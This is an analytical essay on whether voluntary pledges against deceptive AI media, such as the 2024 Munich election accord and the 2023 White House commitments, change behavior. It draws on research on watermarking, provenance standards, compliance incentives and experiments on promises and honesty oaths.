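# Do Voluntary Pledges Against Deceptive AI Use Change Behavior?

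## What the pledges promise and what would count as keeping them

A voluntary pledge against deceptive AI use is a public promise, not required by law, not to mislead people with *synthetic media* (images, audio or video that AI made or substantially altered), or to help stop others from doing so. Such pledges multiplied from 2023, as new tools made synthetic media cheap to produce and hard to tell from real recordings. Much of the worry concerned elections and *deepfakes*, realistic synthetic media that show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake audio appeared to capture a liberal candidate planning to rig the vote. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Both cases were recent when technology companies signed the best-known pledge, as *Tech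 giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) reported.

The pledges are of three kinds, which differ mainly in whose conduct they govern. In a campaign pledge, parties or candidates make promises about their own advertisements and posts. The European political parties signed one, a code of conduct for the European Parliament elections, in April 2024. In an industry election accord, AI developers and online platforms make promises mostly about what other people do with their services. The main example is the Munich accord of February 2024. A party that promised not to post deepfakes breaks its pledge by posting one, but a platform that carries the same deepfake may still be keeping its own pledge, because it promised only to look for deepfakes. The third kind covers AI companies' commitments on synthetic media in general, whether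 or not an election is near. The main example is the set of promises that leading companies made to the White House from July 2023.

### Labels, provenance data and watermarks

A *label* is a notice that the audience can see or hear, such as a line under a post, a logo in the corner of a picture, or a spoken warning. In advertisements it is usually called a disclaimer. Viewers need no software to read a label, but anyone can crop it out or paint over it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that novices can do this easily, and that a forger can just as easily add a label to a genuine photograph. If a platform puts the label on the page and not in the picture, the label is lost when someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere. Sometimes the toolmaker itself lets users remove the label. In August 2026 Google decided to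 allow this for the visible mark on AI content while leaving an invisible one in place, according to Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*.

*Provenance data* is machine-readable information, attached to a file, about the file's origin and history. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped to found. A camera or an AI tool writes a list of statements, called a manifest, and signs it cryptographically, so that any later change to the statements invalidates the signature. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the specifications: checking software can detect tampering with the manifest, and it can detect changes to the file except in the parts that the standard exempts. A valid signature does not mean that a picture is true.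 The manifest is also separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot does not copy it, and re-encoding and most uploads remove it. A manifest is therefore evidence when a file has one, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, but its absence does not indicate anything about the file's origin.

A *watermark* is a signal in the content itself that software can detect. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the most frequently mentioned one, Google's SynthID, which uses an encoder to change a finished picture's pixels imperceptibly and a decoder to detect the changes. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can pass into a screenshot, and Google designed it to survive everyday changes such as compression and resizing. The designers must balance picture quality, the signal's durability and the amount of information it carries. In Google's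 own tests, a version offered to partners caught 99.72% of marked images under worst-case edits while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, compares this detection rate with 83.37% for the next best method. Heavy editing can still degrade the signal, and deliberate attacks are more effective. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the image. Anyone checking a file also needs a detector that recognizes its watermark. The one Google opened to the public in October 2026 recognizes marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so finding no watermark does not show that a human made the file.

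It makes sense to use both a manifest, which holds more information, and a watermark, which is more likely to survive copying and editing. The watermark can hold a reference number that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) and Young and colleagues both recommend. OpenAI now pairs C2PA data with SynthID, as it explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). But even a careful company's marks will go missing from some files, so an unmarked fake on social media does not prove that the company whose tool made it failed to mark it. A fairer test is to make a new file with the company's tool and look for the mark before anybody has copied or edited the file.

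### The Munich accord

On February 16, 2024, twenty companies announced the accord at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of heads of state, officials and diplomats. That number comes from the press release as republished by Truepic (2024), a signatory. The list later grew to 27. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, treats all 27 as original signatories, but the late joiners had less time to act. The 27 include makers of AI tools such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Adobe and ElevenLabs, platforms such as Meta, TikTok, Snap and X, and other companies such as the chip designer Arm. No party or candidate is among them. Each commitment applies only where it is relevant to a company's services (Munich Security Conference, 2024).

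*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers "Deceptive AI Election Content". This means convincing audio, video or images, made with AI, that "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The accord does not cover AI-written text, although chatbots had already helped to spread election misinformation, as the Brennan Center (2024) objected at the time. On a plain reading, it also excludes a fabricated riot if no candidate or official appears in it and it gives no false voting instructions. It excludes fakes made with ordinary editing software, or "cheapfakes", though the signatories acknowledge that these can serve the same purposes. They also exempted models meant for research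 or mainly for business customers.

The two phrases critics tend to quote come from a list of seven goals that precedes the commitments. The prevention goal is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions" against deceptive content. The provenance goal is to attach signals "where appropriate and technically feasible". Because of the "and/or", a company that paid for research into precautions but deployed none would have met the prevention goal as written. The eight commitments, which ran only through 2024, also have qualifiers.

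| Commitment | Qualifying words | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology against deceptive content, including provenance methods | "working toward", "as appropriate" | Whether a new file from a signatory's tool carries a mark; not how much the company invested |
| 2. Assess AI models for election risks | none on the duty itself, but no duty to publish | Nothing, unless the company releases the assessment |
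| 3. Detect deceptive content on platforms | "seeking to detect" | Whether test posts receive a label; not what the company's systems found |
| 4. Address the content they detect | "seeking to appropriately address" | Whether a policy exists; not how often staff applied it |
| 5. Share practices and tools across the industry | "exploring pathways" | Very little, since companies share in private |
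| 6. Tell the public what they are doing | "for instance" | Whether policies and updates are on the web |
| 7. Engage with civil society and academics | "continuing to engage" | Whether the groups confirm contact; not whether it changed anything |
| 8. Support public awareness | "for instance" | Whether campaigns and tools exist; not what voters learned |

The sixth and eighth commitments are the easiest to check but probably matter least to a voter looking at a fake video. The fourth matters much more but is almost impossible to check. It covers only content "we detect", so a platform that searches less is responsible for less, and only the platform knows what it found. The companies also did not promise to remove anything. O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped to win over such a varied group, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told them that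 the companies were not trying "to impose a straitjacket on everybody".

The signatories also left out *verification*, meaning a check by someone other than the signatory. They set no benchmarks or reporting timetable, gave no outside body a right to audit, and attached no *sanction*, or penalty for breaking the pledge. A year later, the Brennan Center tried to judge who had kept the accord. The methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that staff held companies to a stricter standard where the text was binding ("by sharing best practices") than where it only offered examples ("this might include"). That is a sensible way to grade a loose text, but the staff had to take the companies' own accounts of their conduct as true.

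### The White House watermarking clause

The White House commitments are older and firmer on marking AI content. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The fifth of the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "develop and deploy mechanisms that enable users to understand" whether sound or images came from AI, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". The companies also promised tools "to determine if a particular piece of content was created with their system".

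Here an outsider has something to test. Either the file has a mark or it does not, and either the public can use a detection tool or it cannot. In August 2026 reporters for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* did this for thirteen companies, not all of them White House signatories, and found no dedicated public tool at seven. (By then the law required such tools, so this was no longer a test of a pledge alone.)

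The July 2023 text still gives companies leeway. It covers only models more powerful than any then released, and only systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, so existing image generators were exempt. It also exempts content that people can readily tell from reality. The text does not define "robust", so it is unclear whether companies agreed to build a watermark that survives a screenshot or one that survives a determined attacker, which are very different engineering problems.

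Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Four cover the watermarking clause: a mark for audio, a mark for visual content, a detection tool, and work with others on a common technical framework. Two researchers separately scored each company on its public documents and agreed on 75.6% of the first-round scores. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, which suggests that a company could misread its own promise in good faith. Some of the companies make no audio or image generators, so they satisfy the marking indicators without doing anything.

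### Adherence, effect and outcome

That last case shows why asking only whether a signatory kept the pledge is too coarse. *Adherence* is whether a signatory did what it pledged to do. *Effect* is the difference between what the signatory did and what it would have done without the pledge. The public cares about a separate outcome, which is whether people encountered less deception.

Companies could easily have kept the Munich accord without changing their behavior. Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, observed on the day of the launch that the accord "largely outlines initiatives that are already underway". Meta had announced a week earlier that it would label images from leading AI tools, and Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI content. But O'Brien and Swenson wrote on the same day that most of the safeguards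 companies had proposed had not yet rolled out. A public promise might have sped up those safeguards or made them harder to drop. Neither report can settle whether it did, because that depends on what the companies would have done in 2024 if nobody had signed.

Researchers can estimate what would have happened without a pledge by comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign. For example, they could measure how often each group labels synthetic media before and after the pledge.

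| Share of synthetic media with a label (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Non-signatories | 35% | 50% | +15 points |
| Gap between the groups | 5 points | 10 points | +5 points |

A signatory's press office would cite the 20-point rise. But non-signatories rose by 15 points without signing anything, perhaps because labeling tools got cheaper or journalists were asking questions. A critic might compare the groups at the end and report a gap of 10 points, yet 5 of those points were there before anyone signed. Taking the non-signatories' change away from the signatories' change removes both distortions:

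(60 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 5 points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on the assumption that without the pledge, the signatories' labeling rate would have risen by the same 15 points as everyone else's, from 40% to 55%. The groups may start at different rates.

There are good reasons to doubt that for real pledges. One is *selection*, meaning that those who already behave as a pledge asks are more likely to sign it. If the signatories already had a labeling system due for release and would have reached 60% without the pledge, the true effect is zero, but the method still gives an estimate of 5 points. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar even among the White House signatories, the first of which seem to have already had practices that fit the promises. The method can also underestimate the effect. If the pledge shamed non-signatories into labeling more,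 and 5 of their 15 points came from that pressure, then the signatories would have reached only 50% without the pledge, and its effect on them was 10 points. Measurements from several dates before the signing would help show whether labeling had been changing at the same rate in both groups. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the Brennan Center also looked only at signatories, so their work is evidence about adherence but can't be used to estimate a pledge's effect.

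Overlapping promises make it even harder to tell which pledge changed behavior. According to the Brennan Center, half of the accord's first twenty signatories had made the same or similar promises to the White House the summer before, so a real change in 2024 might be due to the earlier pledge. More recently, law has become another possible cause. When OpenAI extended its marking work to text in the European Union in October 2026, it said it did so to comply with the EU's AI Act.

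A pledge can increase labeling without reducing deception. To continue the invented example, suppose signatories' tools produced 1,000 deceptive clips before the pledge and 2,000 after it. If the labeling rate rose from 40% to 60%, the number of unlabeled clips would still rise from 600 to 800. Deception can also fall, or fail to rise, for reasons unrelated to the pledge. The Brennan Center acknowledged in 2025 that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing the result of a major election, but that would be just as true if the accord had done nothing and the danger had been smaller than people feared. Forgers can also switch tools. Midjourney, a popular image generator, did not sign the accord, so someone turned away by a signatory's tool could have made the same picture there, and voters would have seen the fake even though the signatory kept its promise.

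## Why a party that can break a pledge might keep it

Economists and political scientists have spent decades on promises that no court enforces, mostly treaties between states and industry programs on pollution. Much of this work assumes that a signatory weighs costs and benefits. Keeping a pledge costs it something, such as the votes a deepfake might have won or the customers who dislike labels. Call this cost c. Breaking the pledge is costly only if somebody detects the breach and traces it to the signatory, which happens with probability p. The signatory then loses reputation worth R and pays any sanction S. It keeps the pledge when

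c < p(R + S).

Suppose that c is 10, p is 0.2, R is 20 and there is no sanction. The expected loss from a breach is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than 10, so the signatory breaks its pledge. If better detection raises p to 0.6, the expected loss becomes 12 and the signatory keeps its pledge. With p still at 0.2, a sanction of 40 has the same effect, because 0.2 × (20 + 40) is also 12. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, apply a similar test to treaties, in which the punishment must be at least as large as the violator's gain, regardless of how much the violation harmed others.

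Because p multiplies the other terms, detection does not deter a signatory who faces no consequences afterwards. Political parties may be in that position. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, ran an experiment with 4,451 Americans, split about evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democrats, some read about deceptive use by Republicans, and a control group read nothing. The party responsible suffered no significant drop in favorability, even among its opponents. This result weakens the case for campaign pledges that rely on reputation alone, though the respondents read about deception and not about a broken promise. A party that has publicly pledged not to use deepfakes might lose more support for posting one.

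Vague wording also lowers p, because a breach of a vague promise is hard to prove. The Munich accord is vaguely worded and carries no sanction, so compliance depends almost entirely on reputation.

### Two campaigns, and a third that did not sign

What a campaign gives up by abstaining depends partly on its rival. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for the campaign concerned.

| | B abstains | B deceives |
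|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A deceives** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B abstains, A does better by deceiving (5 against 3). If B deceives, A still does better by deceiving (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both deceive and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise with no penalty for breaking it does not change the payoffs in the table. If deceiving carried an expected penalty of more than 2, each party would do better by abstaining, whatever its rival did.

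Repeated play can do the job of a penalty. Under what Downs and colleagues call the "grim strategy", each side cooperates until the other breaks the agreement, and then never cooperates again. A campaign facing a grim rival can take 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 in every round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, restraint pays when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 0.5.

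So a campaign that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one will hold back. A campaign that makes a conditional pledge ("I abstain while you do") is in effect announcing such a strategy publicly. The pledge can sustain restraint if each campaign quickly notices the other's breaches and expects enough further rounds.

Elections are a poor setting for conditional pledges. A campaign deceived on the last day before a vote has no later round in which to retaliate, and a campaign that expects deception on the last day has less reason to hold back the day before. A party that will contest the next election has more to lose by breaking a pledge than a candidate who will retire if defeated. A conditional pledge can also collapse by mistake when neither signatory has broken it, for example if a supporter makes a deepfake on his own initiative and the rival blames the campaign.

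Ambitious promises are harder to sustain than modest ones, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent reduction, but even the threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a reduction of more than 37.19 percent. Similarly, two campaigns might keep a promise to put disclaimers on their official advertisements with little more than mild mutual suspicion, but a promise to give up every misleading edit in a close race would need much stronger enforcement.

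Rivals also differ in how tempted they are to break a pledge. Skaperdas and Grofman (1995), in *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, show that in a two-candidate race the front-runner will campaign more positively and less negatively than the opponent. Their model covers attacks in general, but a deepfake of an opponent is usually an attack, so c is probably higher for the candidate who is behind. A front-runner may therefore give up very little by signing.

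The pledge is harder to sustain if a third campaign, C, has not signed and deceives freely. A and B can each threaten to retaliate if the other breaks the pledge, but C has no pledge to break. If A promised to abstain only while everyone else does, C's deception frees A from its promise, and A's retaliation may then free B. If A and B made their promises conditional only on each other, the pledge can survive, but both are at a disadvantage against C while they keep it. AI companies face a similar problem, because a signatory loses more by turning a customer away when other toolmakers have not signed.

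### Clubs that sell a good name

In voluntary environmental programs, firms promise to pollute less than the law allows. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains why firms would sign such a pledge even when it is burdensome to keep. Some customers, investors and regulators would reward cleaner firms if they could identify them, and a program makes this possible by giving its members a brand. Economists call the brand a club good because, like a golf course, it can be used by many members at once but not by outsiders. Members earn the brand mostly by doing what the program requires.

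The public has more reason to believe a club's promise than a single firm's, since one member can't quietly rewrite the rules. But a firm can also join, enjoy the brand and carry on as before. Potoski and Prakash describe three "swords" against such shirking: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. In the compliance condition, audits and disclosure raise p, and sanctions raise S. Expulsion would take away the brand, which is a penalty only if the brand is worth something.

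It is hard to make a club both strict and large. Strict rules make the club's brand more valuable but drive away firms that would not earn enough goodwill to cover the cost of complying. Lax rules attract many members who change little, and if every firm joins, membership no longer identifies the better ones. The Munich accord, with 27 signatories and no audits, is at the lax end. A club also needs an audience that rewards members, and probably few people choose a social media platform by checking whether it signed. Potoski and Prakash note that audiences may punish a firm for staying out without rewarding it for joining, which would give companies a reason to sign but little reason to do anything afterwards.

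### Pledges that forestall a law

An industry may also sign a pledge to prevent legislation. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers must spend resources to organize and press for regulation. Firms can therefore prevent a law by restraining themselves just enough that pressing for one is no longer worthwhile for consumers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and that getting it passed would cost the public 6. The public would campaign for the law and come out 4 ahead. If the industry pledges restraint worth 5, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the 6 it costs to pass, so the public doesn't campaign. It is better off with the pledge (5) than with the law (4). But if the pledge is worth 1 and people believe it is worth 5, they still don't campaign, and they end up with 1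 instead of 4. Whether forestalling a law does harm therefore depends heavily on whether people can tell what a pledge is worth.

The account implies that firms restrain themselves more when the threat of law grows. Maxwell and colleagues found this pattern in releases of toxic chemicals, measuring the threat by membership in conservation groups. The account may also explain why AI companies have more reason than parties to make promises about deception. A party that deceives suffers little, but Jungherr and colleagues found that news of deceptive AI use by campaigns increased support for strict regulation of the AI industry, including an outright ban on AI development.

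### Signing what one would do anyway

Compliance could be excellent without any of these incentives if parties make only the pledges they expect to keep. Downs and colleagues compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write and sign, and they seldom negotiate one they expect to break. A better measure is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

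von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. She studied a commitment under the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, using yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76%. But among the countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% about four years before they did so. After adjusting for unobserved reasons for signing, such as a government's general commitment to liberal economic policy, she concluded that the commitment itself had little constraining power.

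In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) dispute this, arguing that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. The timing is also ambiguous, because the IMF usually urged countries to remove their restrictions before signing, and some may have done so in order to qualify. That would be an effect of the treaty even though it came before the signature. Similarly, Meta announced AI labels shortly before the Munich accord, and may have done so because of the accord or independently of it.

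### Policy on paper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them, and that these policies often conflict with getting the work done. An organization can avoid the conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the policy for show without changing daily practice. It then has good reason to keep its goals vague and avoid inspection, which would expose the gap. In their example, hospitals undertake to treat patients, not to cure them. A promise to be "seeking to appropriately address" deceptive content likewise commits to an activity rather than a result. Outsiders often accept the policy at face value because that is easier than checking it.

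A firm that adopts a policy without carrying it out is not necessarily committing fraud. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational firms, matched by industry and region, to see why some carried out their social responsibility policies and others did not. Where outsiders knew much less than the firm, managers who did not carry out the policies tended to be faking compliance. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, firms were more often muddling through. Both conditions apply to a social media platform in an election year, because only the platform knows what its systems detected, and some of its audience wants posts removed while others object to censorship.

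Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that another kind of decoupling is now more common, in which organizations carry out a policy but it does not achieve its purpose. If a company attaches provenance data to every image and uploading the images removes that data, an auditor would find that the company had fully kept its pledge, even though voters would see no mark. They add that such organizations tend to build more internal structure, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals.

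The accounts lead to different expectations about what researchers should observe:

| Account | Who signs | What happens to conduct | What would weaken restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club | Those whose audience rewards a good name | It improves after signing, if outsiders check | Members shirk and nobody notices |
| Forestalling a law | Most of an industry under threat of regulation | It improves as the threat grows | The threat fades |
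| Selection | Those already close to the standard | Little changes after signing | A change in the signatory's own interests, with or without a pledge |
| Decoupling | Those under pressure to show a policy | Announcements multiply and practice barely moves | There was little restraint to begin with |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same pledge. For example, a company might sign because it already labels images and wants to discourage legislation, and then neglect the part about detection.

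### Whether a weak pledge is better than none

Defenders of weak pledges can reasonably say that the compliance condition leaves out how people in organizations behave. Some treaty scholars, whom Downs and colleagues criticize, hold that most violations come from ambiguous texts and limited capacity, and that consultation fixes them better than punishment does. Potoski and Prakash describe a similar view of industry programs, in which firms learn from one another what counts as proper conduct. Even Meyer and Rowan, who are skeptical of corporate ceremony, thought that people who publicly commit themselves to a policy also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". An employee who wants money for a detection tool can point to the company's signature. A journalist can quote the pledge to the chief executive, which raises R. The Munich accord gave the Brennan Center commitments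 to grade companies against. Small improvements by thirty companies may also add up to more than large improvements by three.

Downs and colleagues reply that the good record of unenforced treaties comes mostly from shallow ones, so it is weak evidence that persuasion would work for a promise that would seriously hurt the party keeping it. That seems right, so the defense applies only to modest goals such as sharing tools or publishing a policy.

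The more serious objection is that weak pledges do harm by delaying legislation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. This is a problem for defenders of weak pledges, because having many signatories lets small improvements add up but also does the most to persuade people that a law is unnecessary.

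A particular pledge can be blamed for delaying a law only if a law was a real possibility and would probably have worked better than the pledge did. If the legislature was deadlocked anyway, the pledge had little to delay. People must also have heard of the pledge. When Jungherr and colleagues ran their experiments in June 2024, four months after the Munich accord, learning about deceptive AI use still made respondents more favorable to strict rules, but most of them had probably never heard of the accord. Legislators and their staff are much more likely to have known about it, and a pledge could have delayed a law by reassuring them even if voters didn't notice it.

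## Experiments on promises, honesty oaths and reputational warnings

The compliance condition, c < p(R + S), leaves out conscience. If it fully explained behavior, a promise that nobody could check or punish would not change what people did. Economists test this by paying strangers to play a game once, anonymously, and letting only some of them make promises first.

### Promises between strangers

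In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a game in which player A can either quit, which gives both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which pays A $12 unless it lands on 1. If A gets nothing, A cannot tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a 1. A selfish B would take the $14, and an A who expects this would quit, even though both players would average $10 if A trusted B and B rolled.

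When the players could not communicate, 44% of B players chose to roll. When B could first send A a written note, 67% did. In a version that paid each player $7 for quitting, notes from B raised the share who rolled from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B did not increase it.

Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised and didn't. Some of that gap could be selection, since people who already meant to roll had good reason to say so. But selection alone would not have changed the overall share who rolled, which was 57% with notes and 34% without. The notes must therefore have changed what some people did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind rerun, meant to remove any worry about what the experimenters would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

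Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt. In their model, B feels bad about giving A less than B thinks A expects. Let t be B's estimate of how likely A thinks a roll is, and g be B's sensitivity to guilt. B then rolls when

14 − 10gt < 10, or gt > 0.4.

Someone with g = 0.6 takes the $14 if t is 0.5, because 0.6 × 0.5 is only 0.3. If a promise raises t to 0.8, the product is 0.48 and the same person rolls. The promise works because B knows that it raises A's expectations.

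Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, doubted this and tested the effect of a promise separately from the effect of the expectation it creates. Pairs drawn from 192 students in Jena, Germany, chatted by computer, and most promised each other to roll. The computer then picked one of each pair to decide, and gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders could read what someone else had promised the new partner, who did not know about the switch and so expected just as much. If guilt over disappointed hopes were the whole explanation, deciders would have treated both kinds of partner alike. But 73% rolled for a partner who had received their own promise, and only 54% rolled for a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else, about the same as the 52% among deciders who had kept their partner and promised nothing. Vanberg concluded that people care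 about keeping their own word, whatever the other person expects. The statistical tests rest on only six sessions, but the difference is large.

Both explanations suggest limits to what public pledges can do. If Charness and Dufwenberg are right, a pledge has little influence on a signatory who thinks nobody is counting on it, and most voters have probably never heard of the Munich accord. If Vanberg is right, the audience matters less, but the promise affects only the behavior of the person who made it.

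The promises in these games were also in people's own words. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form notes with a single ready-made promise that B could send or withhold, and people behaved much as they did with no messages. A company that joins an existing accord likewise signs a text that others wrote.

### Which oaths make people more honest

In an oath experiment, the researchers decide who takes the oath, so selection can't explain the result. The largest such experiment, reported in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), had 21,506 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. They earned money by sorting numbers, reported their own earnings, and paid a 35% tax on the reported amount. The tax went to the Red Cross, and there was no penalty for lying. One group took no oath, and each of the others took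 one of 21 versions.

| Oath | Key words | Share who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.3% |
| Plain | "I will provide honest information in this study" | 27.5% |
| Specific act | "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 18.5% |
| Rule | "misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 21.5% |
| Honor | "I hereby swear upon my honor" | 28.1% |
| Trust | "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 28.8% |

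On average, the 21 oaths raised the share of income people reported from 82.3% to 86.2%. Ten of them clearly did more than no oath. The best one simply named the act in which people might cheat, and oaths that stated the rule or described misreporting as fraud also did well. Appeals to honor, trust and good character had little effect. Zickfeld and colleagues think precise wording leaves people less room to excuse a lie to themselves. Requiring more effort also helped, at least with the best oath, which raised compliance by 12.6 percentage points when people typed it out and by 5.0 when they ticked a box.

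On this evidence, a promise to label every AI-generated voice in an advertisement should work better than a promise to campaign with integrity, and the White House clause on marking AI images and sound should work better than the Munich accord's "reasonable precautions". But the evidence for precision is weaker than it looks in the table. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues could not show that any other oath worked better than the plain one. They have good evidence that a specific oath works better than none, but only suggestive evidence that specificity makes an oath more effective.

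The best-known finding in research on oaths, from 2012, was that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020 the original researchers and others failed to replicate it. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after outside analysts found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment on car insurance. Zickfeld and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and put their data online, which makes similar problems less likely. But Shaul Shalvi, a behavioral economist who wrote a commentary on the study, told *Scientific American* ("Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior") that researchers still need to repeat the results in other cultures and in the field. Earlier field trials of oaths against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud had mixed or null results.

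The effects are also small. An earlier review of 124 results found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after allowing for journals' preference for positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* pooled seven studies and found an effect of 0.13. Zickfeld and colleagues found an effect of 0.09 for all 21 oaths together.

### Warning politicians that someone is checking

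The experiment closest to real campaigns tested warnings rather than promises. Before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, randomly assigned 1,169 legislators from nine US states where the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had a local partner to three groups. One group received three mailings warning that a bad rating could hurt their reputation and chances of re-election, with examples of PolitiFact's worst verdict, "pants on fire". A second group received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy. The third received nothing.

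Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators whose accuracy PolitiFact or the press had questioned by election day. They found 5 in the warned group (1.3%) and 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The warned legislators got about as much press coverage as the others, so they had not simply said less in public.

The result depends on 27 legislators. Nyhan and Reifler also used one-sided tests, which count only evidence that the letters helped, and the simplest of these gave a p-value just under 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A few more bad ratings in the warned group would have erased the finding. Reason's *Does Correcting Politicians Make Them More Truthful?* objects that the measure may partly reflect the fact-checkers' own beliefs. Because Nyhan and Reifler assigned the letters at random, such a bias should affect all three groups equally, but it could mean that warned legislators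 learned to avoid offending fact-checkers rather than to be accurate.

This study tests monitoring, although people sometimes cite it as evidence for pledges. The legislators promised nothing. The letters warned them that they might be caught and that this would hurt them, which raises the perceived p and R in the compliance condition. The actual risk was low, since PolitiFact's partners rated only 26 of the legislators in the whole period. Nyhan and Reifler enclosed a postcard for recipients to sign and return, but only to acknowledge the letter. In the warned group, 21% returned it, compared with 34% of those who got the milder letter, so the warning may have annoyed some of the people it influenced. A pledge might have a similar effect if it gives journalists a standard to check against, but the effect would then come from the checking, and a letter could achieve the same without a pledge.

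### What an honest label costs a candidate

Many campaign pledges ask candidates to label advertisements made with AI. Scott Brennen of New York University's Center on Technology Policy led an experiment on how voters respond to such labels, described in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research show* (2024). About a thousand people each watched two advertisements for invented county commission candidates, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The advertisements had no label, the label required by Michigan law, or the one required by Florida law. Michigan's label describes the video as "manipulated" and states that it shows things that did not happen, while Florida's states only that generative AI helped create it.

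The labels made viewers rate the candidate as less trustworthy and less appealing. The effects were small, partly because many viewers did not notice the label. Ratings fell among viewers who shared the candidate's party and among viewers judging a candidate with no stated party. Viewers from the opposing party already rated the candidate so low that their ratings had little room to fall. Brennen thinks this pattern makes the drop more serious than its size suggests, because political advertisements rarely change votes and mostly serve to raise money and turn out supporters. In attack advertisements, the label lowered ratings of the attacker but did not change ratings of the target.

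Jungherr and colleagues, by contrast, found that news of deceptive AI use did not significantly hurt the party responsible. The two results are compatible because Brennen's viewers knew nothing about the candidates beyond a short video, while Americans have firm opinions of the Republicans and Democrats. But if both findings hold in real elections, the incentives are perverse, because a well-known party loses little when the public learns of its deception, while unknown candidates lose support by disclosing that they use AI.

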